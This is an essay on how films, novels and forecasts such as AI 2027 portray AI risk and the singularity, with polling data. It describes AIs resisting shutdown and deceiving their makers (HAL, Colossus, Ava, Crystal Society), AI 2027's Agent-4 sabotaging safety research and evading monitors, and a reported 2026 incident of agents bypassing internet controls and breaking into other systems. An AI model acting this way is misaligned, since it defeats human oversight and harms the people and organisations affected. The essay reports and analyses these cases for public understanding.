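# How Video Games, Novels and Films Shape Public Understanding of AI Risk and the Singularity

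## The ideas these works try to convey

Some films, prose fiction and video games about artificial intelligence (AI) deal with AI risk, the possibility that people will build machines they can no longer control. The results could range from mass unemployment to human extinction. A related idea is the technological singularity, a hypothetical point at which technological change, usually driven by AI, becomes too fast for people to predict or control. Mathematicians set out both ideas in essays, but many people know them mainly from stories.

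1. People may build a superintelligence, meaning an AI that far exceeds them at nearly all mental work. This could happen quickly, because AI can help to design better AI.
2. High intelligence would not by itself give such an AI good goals.
3. Almost any goal would give it reasons to gain resources and to avoid shutdown.
4. It could therefore do great harm without any ill will towards people.
5. Competition pushes companies and governments to go ahead anyway.

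Each of these claims is open to dispute, and a person can accept some and reject others.

### The intelligence explosion and the singularity

The British mathematician I. J. Good gave the idea of AI designing better AI its classic form in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He imagined a machine far better than the cleverest human at every kind of intellectual work. Since that work includes designing machines, it could design a better machine, which could then design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He thought it more likely than not that someone would build the first such machine before the end of the twentieth century. He wrote that it would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

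The singularity is famous largely because of Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University and prize-winning science fiction novelist. According to his *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, he first put the idea in print in *Omni* magazine in January 1983. He made the full argument ten years later, at a symposium that NASA co-sponsored. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and added that he would be surprised if it arrived before 2005 or after 2030. Extending Good's reasoning, he argued that once something smarter than humans drives progress, progress speeds up and includes the creation of still smarter machines on a still shorter time scale, until our models of the future stop working.

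Vinge, who wrote science fiction himself, said that writers in the genre who tried to extrapolate technology in detail increasingly felt "an opaque wall across the future". Anyone who dramatises the singularity faces the same difficulty, because a story needs events that an audience can follow, and Vinge claimed that people could not follow the events of the singularity.

The feedback loop sounds dramatic because, on paper, it can fit an unlimited number of AI generations into a short, fixed period. If the first generation takes two years to build and each later one takes half as long as the one before, the building times are 2, 1, ½, ¼ years and so on. Ten generations take about 3.996 years, and the total never passes four years however many more follow.

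The constant halving produces this result. If the first generation takes *a* years and each later one takes a fixed fraction *r* of its predecessor's time, the total approaches *a*/(1 − *r*). When the first generation takes 2 years, that is 4 years if *r* is 0.5 and 20 years if *r* is 0.9. The total stays finite only if the building times shrink fast enough. If they are 2, 1, ⅔, ½, ⅖ years and so on, which is two years divided by the generation's number, the total grows without limit. Ten generations take nearly six years, and a hundred take more than ten years. The acceleration can also stop if no generation can take less than three months, because engineers have to run experiments and factories have to make chips. It then ends with the fourth generation, and progress settles at four generations a year, which is very fast but not an explosion.

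Critics reject the constant ratio because good ideas may become harder to find once researchers have used up the easy ones, and because some parts of the work do not go faster just because the designer is smarter. Even an endless series of generations could add up to a modest gain if each improves on the last by less and less. Vinge himself wrote that the runaway might fail to happen if hardware progress levelled off because nobody managed to automate the design work that sustains it. Defenders can reply that the argument does not need an infinite series, since a handful of generations compressed into a year or two might already outrun safety testing and legislation. This seems a fair reply, but it replaces Good's open-ended explosion with a more modest claim about how slowly institutions react.

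### Goals, resources and indifference

The orthogonality thesis, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom named, holds that a system's intelligence and its goals can vary independently. Intelligence here means skill at achieving goals, so in principle almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal. A chess program gets better at winning as it improves, but no amount of improvement makes it considerate towards its opponent. Likewise, a superintelligence would not necessarily be wise or see that harming people is wrong.

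The thesis is about what is possible, not what is likely. Developers do not pick goals at random, but train current systems on vast amounts of human writing and then on judgments of the systems' answers. This may well pull the systems towards human values, but the thesis implies that there is no guarantee. If the training goes wrong, extra intelligence will not necessarily correct the mistake, and the result is misalignment, a mismatch between what an AI pursues and what its makers or the public want.

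The argument that mismatched goals would be dangerous, and not merely annoying, relies on instrumental convergence, the claim that very different goals supply reasons for the same intermediate steps. An AI trying to cure a disease, one managing investments and one proving theorems would all get further with more computing power and money, and all would fail if somebody turned them off halfway. They don't need a survival instinct or a fear of death to have a reason to avoid shutdown, because that reason comes from the task. The same reasoning applies to attempts to change an AI's goal, since an altered AI would stop working on the original one.

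Together, these claims lead to the idea of an indifferent AI, which harms people as a side effect of pursuing its goal rather than out of malice. The best-known example is a machine that turns everything within reach into paperclips. Such an AI would be like builders who pour a foundation over an ants' nest without having anything against ants.

Instrumental convergence applies most strongly to an AI that plans far ahead and pursues an open-ended goal. A system that answers one question and then stops has little to gain from seizing a data centre. How far the idea applies therefore depends largely on what developers choose to build, and customers pay for systems that carry out long tasks unaided.

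Vinge thought that locking the machine up would fail. He asked readers to imagine being confined to a house by jailers who think a million times more slowly than they do. Over years of the prisoner's own time, the prisoner could surely devise "helpful advice" that happened to lead to release. Vinge was equally doubtful about building in rules like Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics. Rules strict enough to be safe would make the machine less capable than unrestricted versions, and human competition would favour the unrestricted ones.

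### Harm that needs no rogue machine

That last objection is an early statement of race dynamics, the pressure on rival developers to cut safety work because whoever is slower loses. Two companies might both prefer to spend six more months on testing, but if each suspects that the other will skip the tests and release first, it is reasonable for each to skip them. Vinge argued that even if every government understood and feared the danger, work would continue, because the economic and military advantages of automation are so great that a ban "merely assures that someone else will get them first". Competition does make restraint difficult, but it doesn't show that a ban must fail. States have agreed to limit some weapons when they could check on one another, and Vinge did not settle the practical question of whether they could check on AI development.

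Harm could also come from an AI that does exactly what its owner wants. Rulers have always depended on soldiers, officials and workers, any of whom may refuse to cooperate. A company or government with a large lead in AI might need far fewer of them, and would then hold power that nobody else could limit.

People could also lose power gradually, without anyone seizing it. Firms hand decisions to AI because it is cheaper or better, and their competitors have to follow. Governments come to rely less on people's labour and on the taxes from their wages. Citizens may keep all their formal rights, yet the people in charge have fewer reasons to listen to them. Vinge cites a dark remark by the engineer Eric Drexler that, given the power of future technology, governments might decide they no longer need citizens. These effects are systemic, meaning they come from how companies, states, markets and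 institutions interact, so they give a storyteller no antagonist and no moment when the disaster begins.

### Awareness, concern and understanding

A story can affect people's awareness of a risk (whether they have heard of it), their concern (whether it worries them) and their understanding (whether they can correctly explain how it would come about). It can produce awareness without concern, or concern without understanding, so each requires its own kind of question.

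Researchers can measure awareness by asking people what they have come across. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI Topline* (2026) includes the question "How much, if anything, have you heard, read, or seen about Artificial Intelligence". Among 1,330 respondents in February and March 2026, only 4% answered "nothing at all". The question covers AI in general, so a survey measuring awareness of AI risk would have to name the risk.

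YouGov (2023) measured concern by asking 1,989 American adults how concerned they were, if at all, that AI would cause "the end of the human race on Earth". This standard question is flawed because it mixes how likely people think the outcome is with how bad it would be, as a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Don't worry, there's still time to polarize it*, points out. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at one in a thousand may reasonably answer "very concerned".

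Testing whether people understand an idea requires a question with a right answer. One could ask: "A company gives a very capable AI a harmless task. According to AI safety researchers, why might the AI try to prevent people from turning it off?" The possible answers could be that it has come to hate people, that it has become conscious and fears death, that a criminal has reprogrammed it, or that it cannot finish the task once it is off. The last answer is correct and expresses instrumental convergence, while the other three are recognisable film plots.

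Pollsters rarely ask anything like this. The closest example is Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a survey of 2,000 American adults for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk. It included a 16-item test of what AI can already do, on which 24% of respondents got at least 12 items right, 61% got between 8 and 11, and 15% got fewer than 8. Just under half correctly judged AI's ability to deceive people, and fewer correctly judged its ability to act against its own shutdown. Among high scorers, 79% called possible human extinction a good reason not to develop superhuman AI, compared with 48% of low scorers. People who described their own knowledge as advanced or expert tended to hold views close to those of the low scorers. The test doesn't show whether people who know that AI deceives also know why it would. Respondents also first read a description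 of superhuman AI, including the possibility that it might follow human-level AI within weeks, so their answers about its risks are partly reactions to that text.

### Public opinion in late 2026

Most Americans now express some fear that AI could end humanity, though the size of the majority depends heavily on the question. Yahoo/YouGov (2025) surveyed 1,770 adults on October 23–27, 2025, with a margin of error of 3.1 points. Respondents rated how likely each of five predictions was to come true "at some point in the future". For "AI will destroy humanity", 20% chose very likely and 34% chose somewhat likely, for a combined 53% (the figures are rounded).

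In September 2026, the news outlet Politico polled 2,064 adults about the risk that AI destroys humanity (Express News, 2026). Sixty-three percent saw at least a moderate risk, according to Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026). *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) reports that 17% were "almost certain" AI could wipe out humanity, while 22% saw a very small risk or none.

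The 53% and 63% in these two polls shouldn't be read as a rise. A "moderate" risk might mean 2% to one respondent and 40% to another, and neither needs to think extinction is likely. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports that only 27% of 3,008 registered voters polled in May and June 2026 called extinction from AI likely, and only 6% put AI among their two most important issues.

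YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, which compares 2023 with September 2026, is a better guide to change over time. Concern rose from 42% to 61% among liberals and went from 45% to 44% among conservatives. Popular films and games reach both groups, so they are unlikely to explain why concern rose only among liberals, and news and party politics are more plausible explanations.

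People who say they are concerned about AI don't all have the same danger in mind. *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Quinnipiac University poll released on September 30, found that 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Asked which worried them more, 52% chose humans who use AI to do harm and 33% chose autonomous AI agents. Misuse by people is a real danger, but because so many have it in mind, the headline figure for concern is a poor measure of how many people have taken in the argument about indifferent AI.

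The answers to Yahoo/YouGov are also hard to reconcile. 63% thought it likely that AI would become so intellectually advanced that humans could no longer control it, and 61% thought it likely that AI would "never surpass human intelligence". At least 24% must have said both. Both predictions could be true, since a fast machine, or one with many copies, might escape control without being smarter than a person. A simpler explanation is that many respondents call any plausible-sounding prediction likely, as between 53% and 64% did for each of the five predictions, both hopeful and grim.

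There is also little sign that the public expects an intelligence explosion. In the spring, YouGov (2026) asked 1,099 adult citizens how AI compares with professionals at various kinds of work now, and how it will compare in ten years. 34% thought AI was already better than professionals at creating software, and 37% expected it to be better in ten years. For scientific research, the figures were 26% and 28%.

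## What films and television change when they dramatise AI risk

Films about dangerous AI usually keep the first claim of the risk argument, that people may build a machine smarter than themselves, but change much of the rest. The machine hates or fears people, attacks them with visible weapons, and loses. Screenwriters have practical reasons for these changes. The audience has to understand within about two hours who is fighting whom and why, the hero needs a chance of winning, and some characters have to survive.

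### What a plot needs

An antagonist needs a motive that viewers recognise at once, such as rage, fear or a longing for freedom. In the argument about AI risk, the danger comes from the task the machine is given. *Forget Skynet* (Rojas, 2026) gives the example of telling an AI "Get me to the airport as quickly as possible." A human driver knows that this doesn't permit running people over or stealing a car, but it may be impossible to list every such exception in advance. A machine that took the instruction literally would be dangerous even if it felt no hostility. That is hard to act, so in many films the machine becomes conscious and then turns hostile. But consciousness doesn't explain the hostility, and a machine could harm people without being conscious.

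The antagonist also needs a face, or at least a voice. Thousands of copies of a program running in a data centre are hard to film, so directors put the threat into a single body or glowing lens. The audience then sees an individual whom the hero can chase, plead with or shoot, whereas the risk argument is about a system with no single place to attack.

The need for a fight that people can win is a more damaging distortion. A superintelligence would plan a war better than people could, and it would have little reason to start one before it expected to win. It would be unlikely to use humanoid soldiers with guns if an engineered disease could defeat people at less risk to itself. Writers therefore give the machine a weakness that people can exploit. In *Transcendence* (2014), a scientist's uploaded mind copies itself across the internet, trades stocks to fund its research and makes breakthroughs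 in nanotechnology, but a computer virus defeats it. The case for caution about AI rests largely on the fear that people could not put things right after a disaster, and a film in which they do removes that fear.

Because a film lasts about two hours, it tends to focus on one inventor, one machine and one night on which everything goes wrong, whereas the risk argument covers years of work by thousands of people in competing organisations. Films usually cut race dynamics and the gradual loss of human power first, because neither has a single decisive moment. They keep the intelligence explosion more often because it is already fast, but they tend to show it as a sudden awakening and leave out the feedback loop behind it. Television has more time, and *Person of Interest* (2011–2016) spends five seasons on a surveillance AI built for the American government and a rival system whose owners bargain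 for access to the government's data. It still ends with the two AIs fighting each other. A documentary such as *The AI Doc* (2026) can have experts state the argument to camera.

Finally, a film needs living characters, so a writer needs a reason for the machine to spare people or to fail at killing them. In *The Matrix* (1999), the machines keep humans alive to generate electricity. Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy*, calls this highly unlikely and remarks that potatoes would be cheaper to farm. The need for survivors turns a claim about extinction into a story about war or slavery, which people can resist. Nick Bostrom uses the term "good-story bias" for the wider tendency to judge futures partly by how well they would work as plots. A sudden and complete end to humanity would make a poor plot, but that is no evidence about how likely it is.

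### Five machines and what they want

*2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), by Stanley Kubrick and Arthur C. Clarke, is set largely on a spacecraft run by a computer called HAL 9000. The mission's planners gave HAL the aim of making it succeed. They also gave him two conflicting orders, to give the astronauts accurate information and to hide the true purpose of the voyage from them. Rojas quotes an early screenplay in which Mission Control concludes that HAL's "truth programming and the instructions to lie" produced an "incompatible conflict". The pressure on the planners comes from official secrecy about a discovery of alien origin, not from a rival laboratory or a deadline. When HAL finds out that the astronauts may disconnect him, he kills all but one of them. The survivor, Dave Bowman, gets back into the ship and shuts down HAL's higher functions piece by piece.

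This is close to textbook instrumental convergence, since a disconnected computer cannot complete a mission. But the finished film doesn't state this explanation, and even professional critics read HAL differently. Rojas argues that HAL does not need to hate anyone. ABC News' *AI might be watching you* (2026), an article by two Associated Press film writers, describes him as "maliciously eliminating the astronauts". Goode (2018), in *Life, but not as we know it*, describes a benign assistant who turns into "a murderous psychopath". If critics can't agree on whether HAL is malicious, a general audience is unlikely to draw one clear lesson about misalignment.

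*Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970) keeps far more of the argument. The American government builds Colossus to control its nuclear weapons and prevent war, then learns that the Soviet Union has built a similar machine, Guardian. The two computers ask for a link. The American president agrees, partly in the hope of finding out what the Soviet machine can do. Their exchange begins with elementary multiplication and soon goes beyond the mathematics that humans understand. When the two governments cut the link, each computer launches a missile to force them to restore it.

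Colossus pursues the goal its makers gave it, an end to war, by ruling the world. It also resists shutdown and gathers resources, planning a larger computer complex on Crete that would displace the island's 500,000 people. The programmers' attempt to overload it and a secret plan to disarm the missiles both fail, and the film ends with Colossus in control. But it also sounds like a human dictator when it predicts, through a voice synthesiser it built for itself, that its designer will come to love it. Few people saw the film on release. It took $308,828 at the cinemas *Variety* tracked, against a budget of $2 million.

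James Cameron's *The Terminator* (1984) introduced Skynet, a computer network that the American military built to run its defences. *Terminator 2: Judgment Day* (1991) explains why it attacks humanity. As Rojas recounts, Skynet becomes self-aware, frightened humans try to shut it down, and it fires nuclear weapons at Russia because it knows that the counterattack will kill its enemies in the United States. A human army under John Connor defeats it after a long war. The first film is mostly about a cyborg that Skynet sends back in time to kill Connor's mother, who crushes it in a hydraulic press.

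Skynet acts in self-defence, so Eden's description of it as simply malevolent is a little unfair. The films depart from the risk argument by removing the link between the machine's survival and its task. An AI whose goal was to defend the United States would have a reason to avoid shutdown, but none to provoke an attack that devastates the country. Skynet evidently dropped its assigned goal and acquired a new one when it became self-aware, but the films don't explain how. A viewer could learn from them that a machine may resist shutdown without learning why a machine with a harmless job would do so.

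In Alex Garland's *Ex Machina* (2014), a robot called Ava wants to escape from the remote house where it was built. Nathan, the head of a search-engine company, built Ava there in secret, and he invites a young programmer, Caleb, to judge whether it can really think. No competitor is pressing Nathan, although he regards machines like Ava as inevitable. He plans to wipe Ava's memory after the test, which gives Ava a good reason to leave. Ava pretends to be in love with Caleb, who reprograms the locks to let Ava out. Ava then kills Nathan, leaves Caleb trapped in the building and flies away in the helicopter meant for Caleb.

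Ex Machina keeps Vinge's argument about the prisoner who thinks faster than the jailers almost intact, but Ava uses seduction instead of "helpful advice". She shows no hatred towards Caleb, and Goode describes her as indifferent to what happens to him. Goode also reads the film as the story of a woman who frees herself from one man who objectifies her and another who wants to rescue her. On that reading, Ava leaves Caleb behind as part of an escape that the audience may well cheer, and their sympathy for her may obscure the warning about deceptive machines.

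Spike Jonze's *Her* (2013) depicts a singularity without a catastrophe. Theodore, a lonely man, falls in love with Samantha, the voice of an operating system he has bought. Samantha wants to learn, and wants it more as her abilities grow. She turns out to be talking to 8,316 others and in love with 641 of them. The operating systems upgrade themselves together and then leave for somewhere that Samantha can't explain to him. Nobody tries to stop them, and the company that sold them hardly appears. Jonze avoids having to show what lies beyond Vinge's "opaque wall" by keeping the camera on Theodore, who can't see past it either. The film conveys well how far a superintelligence might outgrow human concerns, but Jonze doesn't consider what would happen if the operating systems needed the resources that people live on.

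### Indifference and institutions

Of these five films, *Colossus* comes closest to portraying an indifferent AI, followed by *2001*. Two lighter films also portray one well. In *WarGames* (1983), the danger is a military computer that can't tell a game from a real nuclear war. In the children's film *WALL-E* (2008), a ship's autopilot called AUTO keeps humanity from returning to Earth, without malice, because it is still obeying an order a company gave centuries earlier. The ship's passengers have handed over so much of their thinking to computers that they can barely walk. This is probably the most widely seen depiction of people giving up power gradually and by choice.

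Institutions are rarer, and they usually appear only as the source of the weapon. *Colossus* is an exception, because two rival governments make the disaster worse as each tries to learn the other's secrets. In *The Mitchells vs. the Machines* (2021), the head of a technology company says it was a bad idea to hand people's data to a "hyper-intelligent AI as part of an unregulated tech monopoly". The joke points to a systemic cause, but in the plot the AI rebels for a personal reason, after the company discards it for a newer product.

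In the 2025 film *M3GAN 2.0*, a defence contractor builds a military robot, Amelia, from the stolen designs of a killer doll, and Amelia stops taking orders. The doll's inventor, who now campaigns for government oversight of AI, rebuilds the doll to fight Amelia. The film includes a careless contractor and a public argument about regulation, but the threat ends when one robot destroys another.

*Mission: Impossible – The Final Reckoning* gives states a larger role. Its AI, the Entity, takes over one country's nuclear arsenal after another and plans to survive the coming war in a secure data vault. Several governments would rather control the Entity than destroy it, and the American president has to decide whether to strike other nuclear powers before the Entity captures their missiles. The film fairly depicts rivals who cannot risk trusting one another. But although governments create the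 danger, the film resolves it through one man's nerve, when the hero's team traps the Entity in a storage device with a split-second theft.

### A survey of 115 fictional AIs

A few famous films are a poor sample of fiction as a whole. Osawa, Miyamoto and colleagues (2022), in *Visions of Artificial Intelligence and Robots in Science Fiction*, aimed to describe a wider range of fictional machines. They held online discussions with 15 experts from Science Fiction and Fantasy Writers of Japan, then chose seven of them, six critics and a writer, to help select the machines. The experts looked for a range of periods and media, works with social impact, and unusual machines. When several AIs were similar, they chose the original.

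The result was 115 AIs from works published between 1912 and 2019. Two experts scored them on a five-step scale for nine traits: friendliness to humans, generality (the range of things it can do), consciousness, language ability, learning, connection to a network, physical presence, human shape, and whether it acts as part of a crowd. Their scores agreed closely, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.86, where 1 is perfect agreement after correcting for chance. The researchers then used cluster analysis, which sorts cases by how similar their scores are, and found four groups.

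| Group | Number | Example | Friendliness | Generality | Consciousness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 46 | Astro Boy | 0.84 | 0.41 | 0.85 |
| Buddy | 26 | HAL 9000 | 0.56 | 0.34 | 0.84 |
| Infrastructure | 25 | Skynet | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.81 |
| Machine | 18 | Robot Mother in *The Mechanical Mice* | 0.58 | 0.04 | 0.08 |

The scores are group averages on a scale from 0 to 1. "Buddies" are conscious tools, such as vehicles, that work alongside a person. Osawa and colleagues note that some of them go out of control because of dilemmas in their orders, which fits HAL. "Infrastructure" AIs are highly networked systems that often manage facilities.

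The AIs in this sample are friendly on average, with a mean score of about 0.73 when the four group averages are weighted by group size. The group that includes Skynet scores almost as high as the one that includes Astro Boy. The link between ability and consciousness matters more for the risk argument. The two groups with moderate or high generality, the human and infrastructure AIs (71 in all), are also highly conscious on average, while the unconscious machines are narrow and learn little. No group combines broad ability with a lack of consciousness. Individual exceptions may exist, but a reader of these works would get little practice imagining a very capable machine with no inner life, which the paperclip maker could be.

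The study can't show how often any kind of AI appears in fiction, because the experts looked for variety and left out imitations. Audiences see the imitations too, and may learn most from what they see repeatedly. Only seven of the 115 AIs first appeared in films, compared with 93 in novels, and all but eight come from works first published in Japan or the United States. A machine that millions of people know counts the same as one from an obscure short story. The nine traits also leave out what the AI wants, why it wants it and how the story ends. The researchers recorded how many people or organisations made each AI but decided that this did not suit a numerical scale, so the study contains almost nothing about institutions. It also did not test any effect on readers.

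### The case against the robot uprising

Eden wrote for policymakers on behalf of the Sapience Project, a London think tank. He argues that Hollywood has attached the word "singularity" to a fairy tale in which humanity fights an army of hostile robots, and that the public has largely ignored subtler machines such as those in *2001* and *Ex Machina*. He says nearly all serious writers on the subject reject the idea of a robot uprising because they see no reason for a machine to spontaneously develop human malice. They worry instead that machines would be indifferent to people, which Eden compares to how people hunted the sea mink to extinction without setting out to exterminate it. He thinks critics have often derailed the debate by attacking film plots as if they were the researchers' hypotheses.

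Goode, a media scholar at the University of Auckland, argues that mainstream science fiction has helped to entrench the idea that technology "either serves us or enslaves us", which leaves out who owns AI, who oversees it and who gains from it. He makes a similar complaint about researchers' and entrepreneurs' warnings of superintelligence, including Bostrom's paperclip machine, because they describe what will happen to "humans" without specifying which humans. Eden would be satisfied if the public pictured an indifferent AI instead of Skynet. Goode would consider that a better story, but one that still leaves out the political questions.

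Goode's point is easier to verify because it concerns what the works contain, and companies and regulators are indeed marginal in most of the films above. Eden's claim that one picture has displaced another is causal. It assumes that people would have paid attention to the subtler argument if they hadn't encountered the Terminator first, when they might never have heard that argument. His evidence of confusion consists mainly of press articles, including some in the *Guardian* and *Ars Technica*. These show that some journalists mixed up films and hypotheses, but they don't measure what the public believed. Fear of an uprising hasn't replaced every other worry either, since more respondents in the Quinnipiac poll worried about people misusing AI than about AI acting by itself.

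Goode offers the best defence of the films. He argues that public debate needs more than knowledge, because AI is technical and its future is doubly abstract. People also need "evocative stories" that catch their attention and help them engage with the subject. Even an inaccurate film can do this if someone corrects it. In May 2014, Stephen Hawking and three other scientists used the release of *Transcendence* to warn newspaper readers that dismissing intelligent machines as science fiction could be the worst mistake in history. The film gave them an occasion and a shared example for an argument that was missing from the film. Films are less useful when nobody follows them up in this way, and most viewers have no expert to talk to afterwards.

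Events in 2026 gave critics another reason to return to these films. In July, the South China Morning Post's *8 Hollywood films where AI is front and centre* (2026) described its selections as films that "strikingly foretell the tech's consequences". In September, Rivers, Nadworny and colleagues (2026) introduced the long history of killer AI in cinema in *Cineplexity*, a feature for the American broadcaster NPR, by remarking that such fiction now feels "more real than ever". The Associated Press article that ABC News ran quoted Cameron's complaint from 2023, "I warned you guys in 1984 and you didn't listen". Hindsight makes the films on all such lists seem more prescient than they were. *Blade Runner* (1982) imagined a Los Angeles of 2019 with video calls, but also with flying cars and artificial people almost indistinguishable from real ones.

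Rojas makes a more exact comparison between HAL in *2001* and an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI models in a cybersecurity test bypassed the controls meant to keep them off the internet, communicated through unauthorised channels and broke into the systems of other organisations, including the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI named persistence as one of the causes. When agents faced tasks that they apparently could not solve, some gave up, while others reasoned harder and tried increasingly risky methods. In Rojas's view, HAL and these agents share a basic problem, because both treat safeguards or people as obstacles to their assignments. The comparison is imperfect, since HAL's trouble began with contradictory orders rather than tasks that were too hard. The incident makes *2001* look more realistic but does very little to support *The Terminator*'s version of AI risk, because nothing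 in the account suggests that the agents had turned against humanity.

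## Novels and written scenarios of runaway AI

Novels can keep much of what films cut. A novel can cover fifty million years at no more expense than a single night, and can follow a government or an economy for chapters without adding a chase scene. A narrator can also state a character's reasons directly. Kubrick's film *2001* leaves viewers to guess why HAL kills the crew, but Clarke's novel, written alongside the film and published the same year, explains that HAL's conflicting orders led to the killings. Readers of the novel therefore have much less reason than viewers of the film to think HAL is malicious.

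### Minds that an author can't write

The singularity is hard to portray in prose too, because nobody can convincingly write the thoughts of a being far smarter than themselves. In the 1960s, Vinge proposed a story about the first human with superhuman intelligence to John W. Campbell, the editor of *Analog* magazine. Campbell replied, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." An author would have to be superintelligent to work out a superintelligence's best plan. An author can spend a month on a remark that a character makes in a second, and can arrange the plot so that the character's guesses turn out to be right. But these techniques produce someone like Sherlock Holmes, who is quick and well informed, rather than a mind that readers could not follow.

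Vinge left the singularity itself out of *Marooned in Realtime* (1986). People in the novel can seal themselves inside "bobbles", spheres in which time stops. A few hundred of them come out to find that everyone else vanished in the twenty-third century, and fifty million years later they are still arguing about why. Some suspect a war or an alien attack, while others think humanity turned into something greater. Vinge never settles the question. Readers can still see technology accelerating, because the travellers who left latest own by far the most powerful machines. But they don't see what the change did to companies and governments, or any reason to think it was a disaster. They get a strong sense of what a singularity would be but learn almost nothing about misalignment.

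In Vinge's *A Fire Upon the Deep* (1992), the laws of nature allow greater intelligence further from the galaxy's centre, so godlike "Powers" live at the edge and the human characters live further in. Researchers from a human colony open an ancient archive, hoping to profit from it, and wake a Power that takes over whole civilisations. Vinge shows the disaster mainly through the people who flee it and through messages on a galactic network, where accurate warnings get lost among rumour and propaganda. The novel gives a good account of how institutions might fail to respond, and even the remedy does widespread harm by cutting huge numbers of civilisations off from advanced technology. But readers learn little about what the Power wants beyond domination, which makes it more like Skynet than the paperclip maker.

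In *Accelerando* (2005), the British writer Charles Stross keeps the focus on ordinary people for as long as he can. The book consists of nine linked stories about three generations of one family, set roughly a decade apart. Manfred Macx starts out giving away business ideas in a recognisable near future. By his grandson's time, machines have taken apart the inner planets to build computers, and humans are refugees in the outer solar system. A new economy, rather than a machine army, drives them out. "Economics 2.0" is so fast and complicated that nobody can take part without ceasing to be human in any familiar sense, and the beings who can take part descend partly from automated companies. Few novels give a better picture of people losing power gradually, through competition. Stross also includes short summaries of the state of the world at each stage, which would be hard to film. He doesn't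 show the inner lives of the new beings, and the family's robotic cat, which turns out to be much smarter than its owners, rarely reveals its plans.

Max Harms's self-published novel *Crystal Society* (2016) tells the story from inside an AI, which works because this AI is limited. Several minds share one robot, each with a single purpose, such as safety, growth or gathering knowledge. The narrator, Face, wants humans to know it and think well of it. The minds bargain for control of the body and present themselves to the scientists as one obedient robot while secretly looking for a way out of the laboratory. The novel shows instrumental convergence from within, as minds with different purposes agree that they need money, freedom and protection from shutdown. It also shows why a charming machine need not care about anyone's welfare, since Face is charming for its own ends. However, a first-person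 narrator sounds human and is easy to sympathise with, even when its goals are not human. The first book also covers less of the wider economy than Stross does, because Face's view of the world begins in one laboratory.

### A forecast in the form of a story

The best-known recent story about runaway AI, *AI 2027* (2025), is also a forecast. Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and colleagues published it as a website, with dated entries describing how AI might escape human control. Kokotajlo had left OpenAI because he thought the company was acting recklessly, according to The Star's *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025). Luisa Rodriguez and Elizabeth Cox report that millions of people, including US Vice President JD Vance, have read the scenario. Others know it from video versions.

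Kokotajlo and his colleagues began by extending existing trends in computing power and test scores. They wrote the first period, up to mid-2025, then worked out what would follow, one period at a time, until they reached an ending. Then they threw the draft away and did it again. They also ran about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people play the parts of companies and governments, and took comments from more than 100 readers. Finally, the blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the text to make it more engaging.

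At the centre of the story is OpenBrain, an invented American company that builds AI to speed up its own research. The authors put figures on the feedback loop that films usually leave out:

| Date in the story | OpenBrain's best model | Speed of algorithmic progress, compared with humans alone |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Agent-1 | 1.5 times |
| January 2027 | Agent-2 | 3 times |
| March 2027 | Agent-3 | 4 times |
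| June 2027 | Agent-3 | 10 times |
| September 2027 | Agent-4 | 50 times |

*AI 2027* attributes about half of all progress in AI to better methods, which it calls "algorithmic progress," and the other half to extra computing power. Computing power grows at its normal rate in the story, so making algorithmic progress ten times faster speeds up overall progress only about fivefold. In September, 300,000 copies of Agent-4 think about 50 times as fast as humans, but they speed up algorithmic progress by only about 50 times because they have to wait for experiments to run. Including such bottlenecks answers some of the usual objections to Good's intelligence explosion, but readers have to accept the scenario's guesses about how much they matter.

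In mid-2026 China starts to merge its AI companies' research under a single leader, DeepCent, and in February 2027 its spies steal Agent-2, which gives both sides a reason to hurry. Agent-4 is misaligned because its training rewarded success at difficult tasks and rewarded claims that looked honest whether or not they were. It cares no more about people than most people care about insects. It does not try to escape, since it expects OpenBrain to let it design its own successor, but it sabotages some of the safety research. The monitors become suspicious when adding random noise to copies of Agent-4 makes them better at some of that work. In October, a whistleblower leaks the story to the *New York Times*, and a committee of company leaders and officials has to decide whether to keep using Agent-4.

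In the race ending of *AI 2027*, the committee votes 6–4 to carry on. Agent-4 builds Agent-5, which is loyal to Agent-4 and becomes a trusted adviser to the American government. The American and Chinese AIs then arrange a peace treaty that looks generous to both countries but serves only the AIs. Most people live in luxury for a while. In mid-2030, the AI that the two systems designed together kills the remaining humans with biological weapons because they are in the way of its factories.

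In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, the committee votes 6–4 the other way. Researchers cut the link between the copies of Agent-4, question them separately and catch them telling contradictory lies. OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down, builds less capable models that reason in readable English, and uses them to develop safer successors. Humanity survives and grows rich. But a committee of ten to twenty executives and officials controls the AIs, and the world government that eventually forms is obviously under American control. Hardly any of the films in the previous section consider the danger that a few people could hold this much power through AIs that obey them.

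The race ending is closer to a forecast than the slowdown ending. Kokotajlo and his colleagues wrote the race ending by asking what seemed most plausible at each step. They wrote the slowdown ending afterwards because they wanted a more hopeful outcome, and they admit in a note that it was harder to write because they had to steer towards that outcome from a bad starting point. They also insist that it is not a recommendation. They published their recommendation in 2026 in a sequel, *AI 2040: Plan A*, in which America and China agree to a slowdown that each can verify, and superintelligence arrives only in 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that Kokotajlo and his colleagues expected much of their audience not to listen.

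### Why the dates persuade

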